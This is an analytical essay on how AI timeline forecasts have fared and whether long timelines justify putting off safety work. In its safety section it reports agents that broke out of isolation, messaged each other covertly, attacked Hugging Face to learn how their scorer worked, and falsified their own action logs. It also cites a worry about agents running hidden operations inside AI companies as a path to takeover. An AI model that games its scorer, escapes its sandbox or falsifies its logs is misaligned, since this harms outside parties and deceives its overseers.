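That result came from a spreadsheet error. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at a date, and 62 predictions were labeled "expert authority" there, the same as the number of supposed experts. AI researchers who supported a date with a model or an argument were therefore counted as laypeople. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AGI, were in the non-expert group, while the experts included Darrach, the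 *Life* reporter whose quotation Minsky had disowned. Good and four others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the mistake, which also undermines the same claim in their 2014 paper.

Armstrong then compared the predictions again, sorted by the forecaster's occupation:

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
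| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts do look different. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the difference doesn't show which group was more accurate. The error invalidates the evidence that experts forecast no better than laypeople, but it isn't evidence that they forecast better.

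The database is also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in an edited version came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. That version contained only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. Researchers who thought AI needed unknown ideas had little reason to publish a date, so the database probably leaves out many of the most sceptical.

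Armstrong and Sotala had another reason to distrust forecasts that doesn't depend on the faulty column. They distinguished grind, which is progress through hard work and money, from insight, which needs an unexpected idea. Managers can predict grind fairly well, but nobody knows how to predict insight. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, and they guessed from the problem's age that a proof probably wasn't imminent. Laplace's rule, with each year since 1859 counted as a failed attempt, would have given about an 8% chance of a proof within the next 14 years. Alpöge and Claude proved it in the fourteenth year. The proof came early even though the guess was reasonable, so the unpredictability of insight is not in itself a reason to expect a long wait.

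### Right dates, uncertain reasons

Anyone who said between 1956 and 2012 that human-level AI was decades away was right that it would not arrive for at least ten years. This record deserves some weight against the optimists, who had better credentials but were repeatedly wrong. It is much weaker evidence that missing breakthroughs held AI back, because a shortage of computing power would have caused the same delay.

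In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he said it was possible. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. Suppose one sceptic in 1961 had said AI would have to wait for computers a million times faster, and another had said it would have to wait for a new idea. Both would have been right that AI was decades away, so their dates alone could not have shown which of them understood the problem. The history of particular tasks is more informative, and it partly supports both. Chess mostly needed faster computers, while translation also needed a way to learn from examples.

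A sceptic could be right about the timing for a bad reason. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book arguing that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove. Muehlhauser found the argument unpersuasive because Taube never explained why the theorem would stop a machine but not a brain. Taube's pessimism about the next few decades was still as accurate as Shannon's, but Shannon deserves more credit because he also described the kind of machine that would eventually work.

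## How have long forecasts fared since deep learning took off?

Surveys of AI researchers since 2016 have been much larger than Michie's and have covered narrower achievements as well as human-level AI. AI has now reached several of those achievements, so the forecasts can be compared with the actual dates.

### Three rounds of the same survey

In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance within nine years and even odds within 45. A smaller group answered a similar question about when machines could do every occupation. Grace and others repeated both questions in 2022 and 2023:

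| Survey | Respondents | Even odds that machines beat people at every task | Even odds that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those fourteen months. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, kept the questions mostly identical but drew the 2023 sample from six conferences and journals instead of two.

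The changes are more informative than the dates themselves, because the dates contradict each other. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, yet respondents in 2016 expected the second milestone 77 years after the first. Deployment delays can't explain that gap, because the question was only about whether such machines "could be built". Respondents also expected it to take 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, for machines to be able to do an AI researcher's job. They seem to have answered each question without checking that their answers were consistent.

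Other features of the 2016 answers suggest guesswork. Researchers with first degrees from Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America in 74, while seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. Respondents asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% expected a wait almost 30% shorter than those asked for the chance by a fixed year. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the headline year also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves.

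In four years, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five groups of forecasters, finds that all five shortened their estimates and considers none of them especially reliable.

The median Metaculus forecast may have stopped falling. A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, reported that as of September 4, 2026, the site's median was February 2033, more than six years away. A blog comment is a weak source, but a pause would make sense because the best-known Metaculus question on AGI requires a robot that can assemble a model car, and robots have improved more slowly than language models.

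### Forecasts that assumed a missing insight

Surveys rarely record forecasters' reasons, so it is hard to tell which forecasts relied on the premise that AGI needs new breakthroughs. Original mathematics comes closest to a test of that premise, because many people thought such work needed a kind of insight that AI lacked.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In December 2024 a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of that stature. Their median answer was about 2054, or about 29 years away, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

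If AI had the same chance of success every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but other groups were also surprised. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts an easier version of the question, which also counted AI that substantially assisted in a solution. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter put the chance by 2040 at 81% and another quarter at 30%. At a constant yearly rate, even the higher figure gives only about a 10% chance in the first year, and the lower one gives about 2%.

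Such forecasts looked reasonable because mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 24 years to the end of 2024. Anyone who expected AI to progress at a similar pace was in effect relying on the fourth premise, that people would continue to limit how fast new ideas arrive.

Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, partly because he suspected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the result. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

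Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Eighty of them took part in a 2022 tournament that, according to Hadshar, rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that they gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

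A similar forecast about software failed faster. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work. Two months later he tried some new agents and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

### Todd's scorecard

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened since. Several of the forecasts concern the benchmarks FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems. Another concerns the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses to track progress. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete with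 a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
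| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters on both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

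Todd blames two mistakes. First, he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Second, he misread low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a two-point gain and expects another will soon forecast scores that are far too low.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar error by someone who follows these measurements closely. In January, the best model could complete software tasks of about five hours half the time, and she forecast that this length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The next model, released two and a half months after that one, reached about 12 hours. She warns that METR was running out of hard enough tasks, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. But by March she thought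 her forecast was much too low.

Todd's scorecard supports only limited conclusions. It covers eighteen months, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. Three of the five measures concern mathematics or programming, where AI has improved fastest. The misses also share a cause, the faster progress since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Wiblin cites an index combining 40 benchmarks on which progress has been two to three times faster since then. A forecaster who did not foresee that change would have been too low on most of the measures, so the misses are closer to one large error than to five independent ones.

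How well long forecasts score also depends on when the assessment ends. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reports that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps enough for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. AI did not reach that level, and he moved his AGI forecast later. Long timelines would have looked better in an assessment that ended then.

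### What came later than promised

Forecasts of when AI would handle physical tasks have often been too early. In 2016 Ford and BMW promised fully autonomous cars by 2021. Ten years later nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person can, and robots still struggle with household chores.

The 2016 survey shows both kinds of error. Respondents gave even odds that AI would write high-school essays by 2026, drive trucks by 2027 and work in retail by 2031. ChatGPT could write passable essays in late 2022. AI will probably miss the date for trucks, at least if the milestone means matching human drivers everywhere, and AI systems put in charge of shops still run them badly. The researchers therefore overestimated how hard essays would be for AI and probably underestimated how hard driving would be.

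Forecasts about the economy have held up best. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Wiblin gives some reasons why AI can do long software tasks without replacing many workers. METR's tasks are unusually well specified, and METR compares AI with people who are new to the code, while an experienced employee might need a tenth of the time. AI also fails in half of its attempts at the longest tasks. By METR's rule of thumb, it always succeeds at about a third of those tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never completes the rest. An employer can let AI retry the tasks it sometimes completes, but still needs people for the ones it never does.

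This supports Ege Erdil's kind of long timeline more than the argument from missing breakthroughs. A slow economic response may mean that AI lacks an ability, or only that companies take years to reorganise.

### Kokotajlo's moving dates

People with short timelines have also changed their minds repeatedly. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's past median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

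| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

The first two figures are estimates based on the chance he gave for 2040, and the third was about a "point of no return", not AGI. Still, a leading proponent of short timelines once expected AGI to take about fifty years. His co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2060 as late as 2021.

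Newspapers overstated how much timelines lengthened in 2025. *AI 2027* was set in the year its authors considered most likely, which was earlier than their medians. Several newspapers compared that year with later medians, or with the output of a model that used Lifland's more cautious assumptions. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years.

During 2026 the group's forecasts for earlier milestones moved the other way. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's median in August was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that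 an Automated Coder would take until after October 2070.

A Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. In November he and his co-authors all expected it in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Since August the group has assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would delay all these dates.

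The main reason for the November revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and its 80% figure is a guess. If the estimate is right, it bears directly on the fourth premise. If missing ideas also came 1.7 times as fast, the median wait for three of them, which is 27 years at a rate of one a decade, would fall to about 16, though faster gains on benchmarks may not mean faster breakthroughs.

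*AI 2027* has mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, with more data, their estimate was 70% to 90%. Revenue was an exception, since the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but the scenario's error is small compared with that of the median researcher on mathematics, who expected a wait more than sixteen times too long.

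### How much the record counts against long timelines

Very little of what long forecasts predicted about AGI itself can be checked yet. For example, nobody can directly score a median of 2050 in 2026. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2025, which did not happen. That outcome fits their median of 2061, but it would not have surprised someone whose median was 2035 either. It favors their forecast over one that gave even odds by 2025 by a factor of only 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), which is weak evidence.

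Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Researchers' and Metaculus forecasts also moved earlier. A well-calibrated forecaster can't predict the direction of their next revision, and their median should tend to drift later as years pass without AGI. These revisions therefore suggest that people with long timelines were giving too little weight to fast progress. By late 2025 Lifland's median had moved later again, to 2035, so the pattern is not a reliable guide to the next revision.

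Reaching one milestone early brings AGI closer only if that milestone was delaying it. Suppose that in December 2024 someone expected an AI to prove a Millennium problem in 2054 and AGI to follow ten years later. If original mathematics was the main obstacle and the ten years of work after the proof are still needed, their date for AGI now moves from 2064 to 2036. If the main obstacle was learning on the job, the date may hardly change. Nobody has a complete list of the remaining obstacles, and a sceptic can always name another. But a sceptic who cited AI's weakness at mathematics as evidence of a missing insight, and then keeps the same date for AGI, should explain why.

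Dan Williams, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, divides the view that superintelligence is near into a claim about direction and a claim about speed and scale. Those he calls responsible sceptics dispute only the second. They accept that AI is improving rapidly, don't confidently predict that deep learning is about to stall, and don't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. They can still expect self-improvement to be slower, and social change more gradual, than Kokotajlo does. One of Williams's reasons is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and a transformation of the world within a few years would be the fastest in history.

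Only a modest form of the argument from missing breakthroughs can meet Williams's standard. Someone can accept that scaling will keep producing surprising abilities and still think that AGI needs an idea nobody has had. But the record makes it hard to justify great confidence about which abilities need such an idea, since these forecasts have failed most clearly on that question. Williams admits that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. Sceptics therefore have to allow that people like Kokotajlo may be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

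## Does a long timeline justify putting off safety work?

Toby Ord recalls in his essay for Forethought that before ChatGPT, people with long timelines thought any work on controlling advanced AI was premature. A long timeline doesn't justify that conclusion by itself, and people who argue for waiting seldom state their other assumptions.

### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng, who built AI systems at Google and then at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument for waiting in 2015. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". His reasoning was that Mars might have that problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. Ng relied on the breakthrough premise, saying that human-level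 AI needed "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, if ever.

If AGI does need unknown ideas, people who work on its safety today may be preparing for the wrong kind of machine. Yann LeCun has compared them to people worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*. Engineers made aircraft safe by building them and fixing what went wrong. LeCun expects the same of AI, and sees little to discuss until somebody has a half-credible design. Some safety researchers accept part of this. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose project summary appears in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, thought superintelligent AI was probably many years off and would not use the designs then in use. He suggested that this might favour building up the field's abilities for the long term.

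Researchers who start later will also know more and have better tools, so an hour of their work may achieve more than an hour of work today.

Meanwhile, AI already does harm, and money spent on AGI is not available for dealing with that harm. Ng said that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a Physics Today review of one of Stuart Russell's books, made a similar complaint about the climate, physical safety and privacy. Gary Marcus goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026). He thinks a decade of warnings about extinction has mainly made the leading AI companies richer, and that the safety work that believers in those warnings paid for has produced no demonstrated solution to the core problem. If he is right, postponing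 that work would have done little harm so far, but slow progress could also mean that the problem needs a lot of time.

Ng's comparison was more persuasive when he thought AGI was centuries away. By February 2026 he was saying decades, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. His main evidence in 2015 was that programs had read nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence and still translated far worse than people, which is no longer true. Nor was he ever against all early work. Fortune (2016) reported that he told a conference in San Francisco he didn't object to committees studying killer robots but didn't want to sit on one. His reluctance to take part is a poor reason for nobody to do the work, though it is a good reason for him to work on something else.

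### Russell's reply

Russell answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start worrying about a danger depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because nobody could say in advance how long stopping it would take. He also thought Ng's Mars comparison was wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending enormous sums on building more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

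In a 2016 survey by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, Russell himself answered that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Etzioni took such answers to mean that experts saw no threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change.

The asteroid makes early work look easier than it is. Astronomers would know its path, its date of arrival and the physics of pushing it aside, whereas Ng and LeCun's complaint is that nobody knows the equivalent facts about AGI. Still, Russell's main point is sound. Besides a late date, the argument for waiting needs four assumptions:

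- Serious harm comes only with AGI.
- Preparation is quick.
- Early work won't carry over to the systems that matter.
- There will be clear warning, early enough to act on.

### Harm before AGI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that few people would call AGI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

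OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could hack. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat they discovered that they could exchange messages. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had worked out within hours what answers to submit, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

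The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications. These numbers are approximate because the investigators had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline were about this attack and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, inside "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain them.

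LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack. He is less convincing about the agents, since METR found that they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. But building a sandbox that can contain hundreds of cooperating agents is itself safety work, and OpenAI needed it in July 2026. His diagnosis is therefore a reason to do some safety work now, which would reduce both present harm and later danger.

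Someone who favours waiting can still make the narrower claim that only AGI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, which the attack doesn't refute. But that claim justifies postponing only the work that would be useful against a catastrophe of that scale and not against smaller ones.

### Fifteen years of preparation

The lead time of a preparation is the number of years between starting it and having it ready. Some preparations, such as new laws, can take many years. Suppose that one takes 15 years, and that AGI needs three more breakthroughs, which arrive at an average rate of one a decade. In the waiting-time model, the chance that AGI arrives before the preparation is ready is:

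- Begun now: 1 − e^(−1.5)(1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2) ≈ 19%
- Begun in ten years: 1 − e^(−2.5)(1 + 2.5 + 2.5²/2) ≈ 46%

The median wait for AGI in this model is 27 years, which sounds like plenty of time for a 15-year project. Yet putting it off for a decade more than doubles the chance of finishing too late. The risk is higher still for someone who has doubts about the model, or who thinks AI will speed up research:

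| Assumption | Too late if begun now | Too late if begun in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Three breakthroughs missing, one a decade | 19% | 46% |
| The same, but with a 30% chance that none is missing and AGI has even odds of arriving in each decade | 33% | 57% |
| Three missing, and AI doubles the pace of research | 58% | 88% |

Waiting would be much safer if preparation were quick. A five-year project begun in ten years would finish 15 years from now, as would a 15-year project begun today, so both have the same 19% chance of being late.

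The calculation also leaves out how good the work is. In the first row, work begun now has an 81% chance of being ready in time, and work begun in ten years has a 54% chance. For a funder who could pay for only one of them, waiting would be the better choice if the later work was more than about one and a half times as useful. Researchers with ten more years of knowledge could easily achieve that. So the calculation is a strong reason to start early on slow preparations that wouldn't benefit much from better knowledge of AGI, but a weak reason to start early on other safety work.

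### What carries over

Ng and LeCun's strongest point is their doubt that detailed solutions will survive a change of paradigm, but a description of the problem can last much longer. Dafoe and Russell trace their central worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 described the danger of a machine more intelligent than the people who gave it its objective. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also pursuing an objective, a passing score, in ways nobody had intended. Wiener's description therefore still applies long after the symbolic programs of his time. An advocate of waiting could reply that the description didn't bring anyone much closer to a solution, since Dafoe and Russell said in 2016 that the problem was still unsolved.

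LeCun's turbojet example only partly supports putting off safety work. Nobody could have tested a turbojet in 1920, but engineers had studied metal fatigue since the nineteenth century, when railway axles kept breaking. That research turned out to matter for jetliners, because metal fatigue destroyed early Comets in 1954. But it took fatal crashes to show how much fatigue mattered, and LeCun's method of fixing things as they go wrong is acceptable only if people survive the mistakes. He thinks they would, and this is his main disagreement with Russell.

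### Would there be a warning?

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun argued that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an AI able to dominate humanity can't suddenly appear. But he also said, according to the Korean news site iNews24, that robots will need a completely new kind of AI system. It is hard to be confident of both. Scaling should produce gradual progress, but if AGI depends on unpredictable ideas, there is little basis for promising that the last of them will come with warning.

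Dafoe and Russell give an example from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first atomic bomb was almost twelve years away, so there was some time to prepare, but only for people who understood Szilard's idea.

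In the waiting-time model, a warning of this kind often comes too late. Suppose a government waits to prepare until researchers have made two of the three missing breakthroughs. The third takes another ten years on average. If preparation takes 15 years, it has a 78% chance of finishing too late, and even if it takes five years, the chance is 39%. These figures assume that the government recognises both breakthroughs as soon as they are made, but most of the field took about 25 years to see how much backpropagation could do.

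The warning might instead come from an accident. In her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, calls it a major warning shot. In August she expected that within six months AI agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which she thinks could eventually lead to a takeover. The agents in the July attack were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra fears that later agents will try to hide, so she isn't sure there will be another warning as clear.

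Her forecast is extreme and may well be wrong. But LeCun read about the same attack and took it as evidence of a badly built sandbox. If a leading sceptic and a leading investigator can disagree so completely about such a well-documented incident, the next one may not settle anything either. Anyone who plans to wait for a clear warning should say beforehand what would count as one.

### Villa Serbelloni, 1972

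AI researchers have put off safety work before. In June 1972, ten men spent five days at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, discussing the threats that intelligent machines might pose to humanity. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (2023), the historian Rosamund Powell reconstructed the meeting from archives.

Donald Michie of Edinburgh organised the meeting after almost two years of correspondence with the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for it. The other academics were John McCarthy, Cordell Green of Stanford, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse and Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London. Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow came from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, of the Bank of Scotland, attended as a layman with a personal interest in the subject. The villa's director wrote afterwards that the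 group had "badly needed" social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

Green's outline of the discussion lists these risks, among others:

- People lose freedom as they hand decisions over to machines.
- They lose control of systems too complex to understand.
- Automatic networks that run cities disregard human values.
- AI helps "political megalomaniacs".
- Democracies become tyrannies by using AI to watch, persuade and coerce people.
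- Countries compete ruthlessly to develop AI.

The group also discussed remedies, including state control of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. But the conclusion they signed didn't call for any action. In it, they stated that important social consequences were already visible, and that machine intelligence needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree".

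Balfour doubted that the time was right for such an exercise, and McCarthy reportedly thought it "too early to speculate". That quotation may not be reliable, because Powell takes it from a book by Margaret Boden that says McCarthy refused to attend, although the archives show that he was there.

Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous", partly because the group speculated freely. Michie had them fill in a questionnaire about when human-level machines would arrive and whether they might take over, and he later sent the same questionnaire to 67 computer scientists. The group did, however, put off any limit on its own research.

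Powell suggests two motives, money and optimism about AI. Michie knew that the mathematician James Lighthill was about to recommend that the British government move funds away from robot-building projects like Michie's. Michie's April 1971 plan for the meeting covered only threats, but by June 1972 the agenda gave benefits about as much room. McCarthy wrote in his planned speech that with AI "we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better", so he saw a reason to let AI develop before choosing a policy.

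The evidence about money is circumstantial, and Powell leaves the question of how much each motive influenced each man to further research. Bad motives wouldn't make the group wrong. They had more than fifty years before anyone could plausibly claim to have built AGI, but several of the harms on their list arrived long before that, through methods they hadn't considered. Powell's examples include algorithms that courts use to predict reoffending, and programs so opaque that researchers now work on ways to explain them.

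The group also never said what would show that it was time to start safety work. Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but couldn't find enough money or people. Technical fixes for the programs of 1972 would probably be useless now, but rules about who may search large databases, or a profession trained to audit computer systems, could have lasted.

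### What should come early

Ord explains why some early work lasts better than other work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He describes five effects, the first of which favours waiting and the rest of which favour starting sooner:

| Effect | Ord's example |
|---|---|
| Nearsightedness: distant problems are hard to make out | Someone spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI, then learns that another risk mattered more |
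| Course setting: a wrong direction costs more the longer it lasts | A movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs people with more general skills |
| Self-improvement: lasting skills pay off for longer | A student takes a degree at the start of a career |
| Growth: some work increases the amount of work done later | An hour spent recruiting people leads to a hundred hours of work |
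| Serial depth: some stages can't overlap | Builders have to finish the structure of one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next |

Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific problem was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. Work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if people did it early. These are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, nearsightedness easily outweighs the risk of being late for most detailed research, while the risk of being late easily outweighs nearsightedness for training people and building institutions. He was least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. Long lead times may therefore be more typical of laws and institutions than of research.

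He still wanted some specific research early on, because it can show whether a risk is credible, earn other academics' respect and give a young movement something concrete to do.

Ord's advice also depended on the date. In 2014 he relied on surveys that gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. His own median is now 2038, which makes the time for specialised work much closer. Someone whose median is 2050 expects AGI to be about as far away as Ord did in 2014, and could follow his old advice almost unchanged if the date were certain.

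The arrival date of AGI is uncertain, and *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that this uncertainty favours early work, other things being equal. More people will probably work on a risk as it gets closer, and each extra hour of work achieves less than the one before. An hour spent now on the possibility that AGI comes soon is therefore valuable, because few others will have time to help if it does. In Wiblin's summary of their 2026 interview, Ord similarly says that uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick the most convenient date, and that governments should guard against early AGI while they build the treaties and institutions that take many years. Even someone who is 70% sure that three breakthroughs are missing should give AGI about a one in three chance of arriving within 15 years, which is too high to leave all the specialised work until later.

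## Which safety work gains and which loses if AGI is far off?

In planning safety work, the weight given to a possible arrival date for AGI should depend on its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good the work would do if AGI arrived then. Suppose a researcher thinks AGI is three times as likely to arrive around 2045 as around 2030. Preparing for 2030 is still the better use of an hour if it would do more than three times as much good in that case as preparing for 2045 would do in the later one.

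Safety researchers often assume that their work has the most leverage if AGI arrives soon. They reason that fewer people will have had time to help, and that an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, would be more likely. The fullest challenge to this assumption is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note that compares the leverage of work under different timelines but not how likely those timelines are.

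### Three dates for automated AI research

Forethought considers three dates by which AI might do all the work of AI research. This threshold is narrower than AGI, but AI that passed it could soon lead to transformative AI.

| Date | Who leads | The world by then | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading American companies | Much as it was in early 2026, with no binding treaties on AI | Very fast, mainly through better software |
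| 2035 | Probably the United States, perhaps through new companies or a government project | Used to a decade of AI, possibly after a slump in the industry | Slower |
| 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | AI is part of most institutions, and safety researchers have had twenty more years | Slower still, with time to put human-level AI to work on safety |

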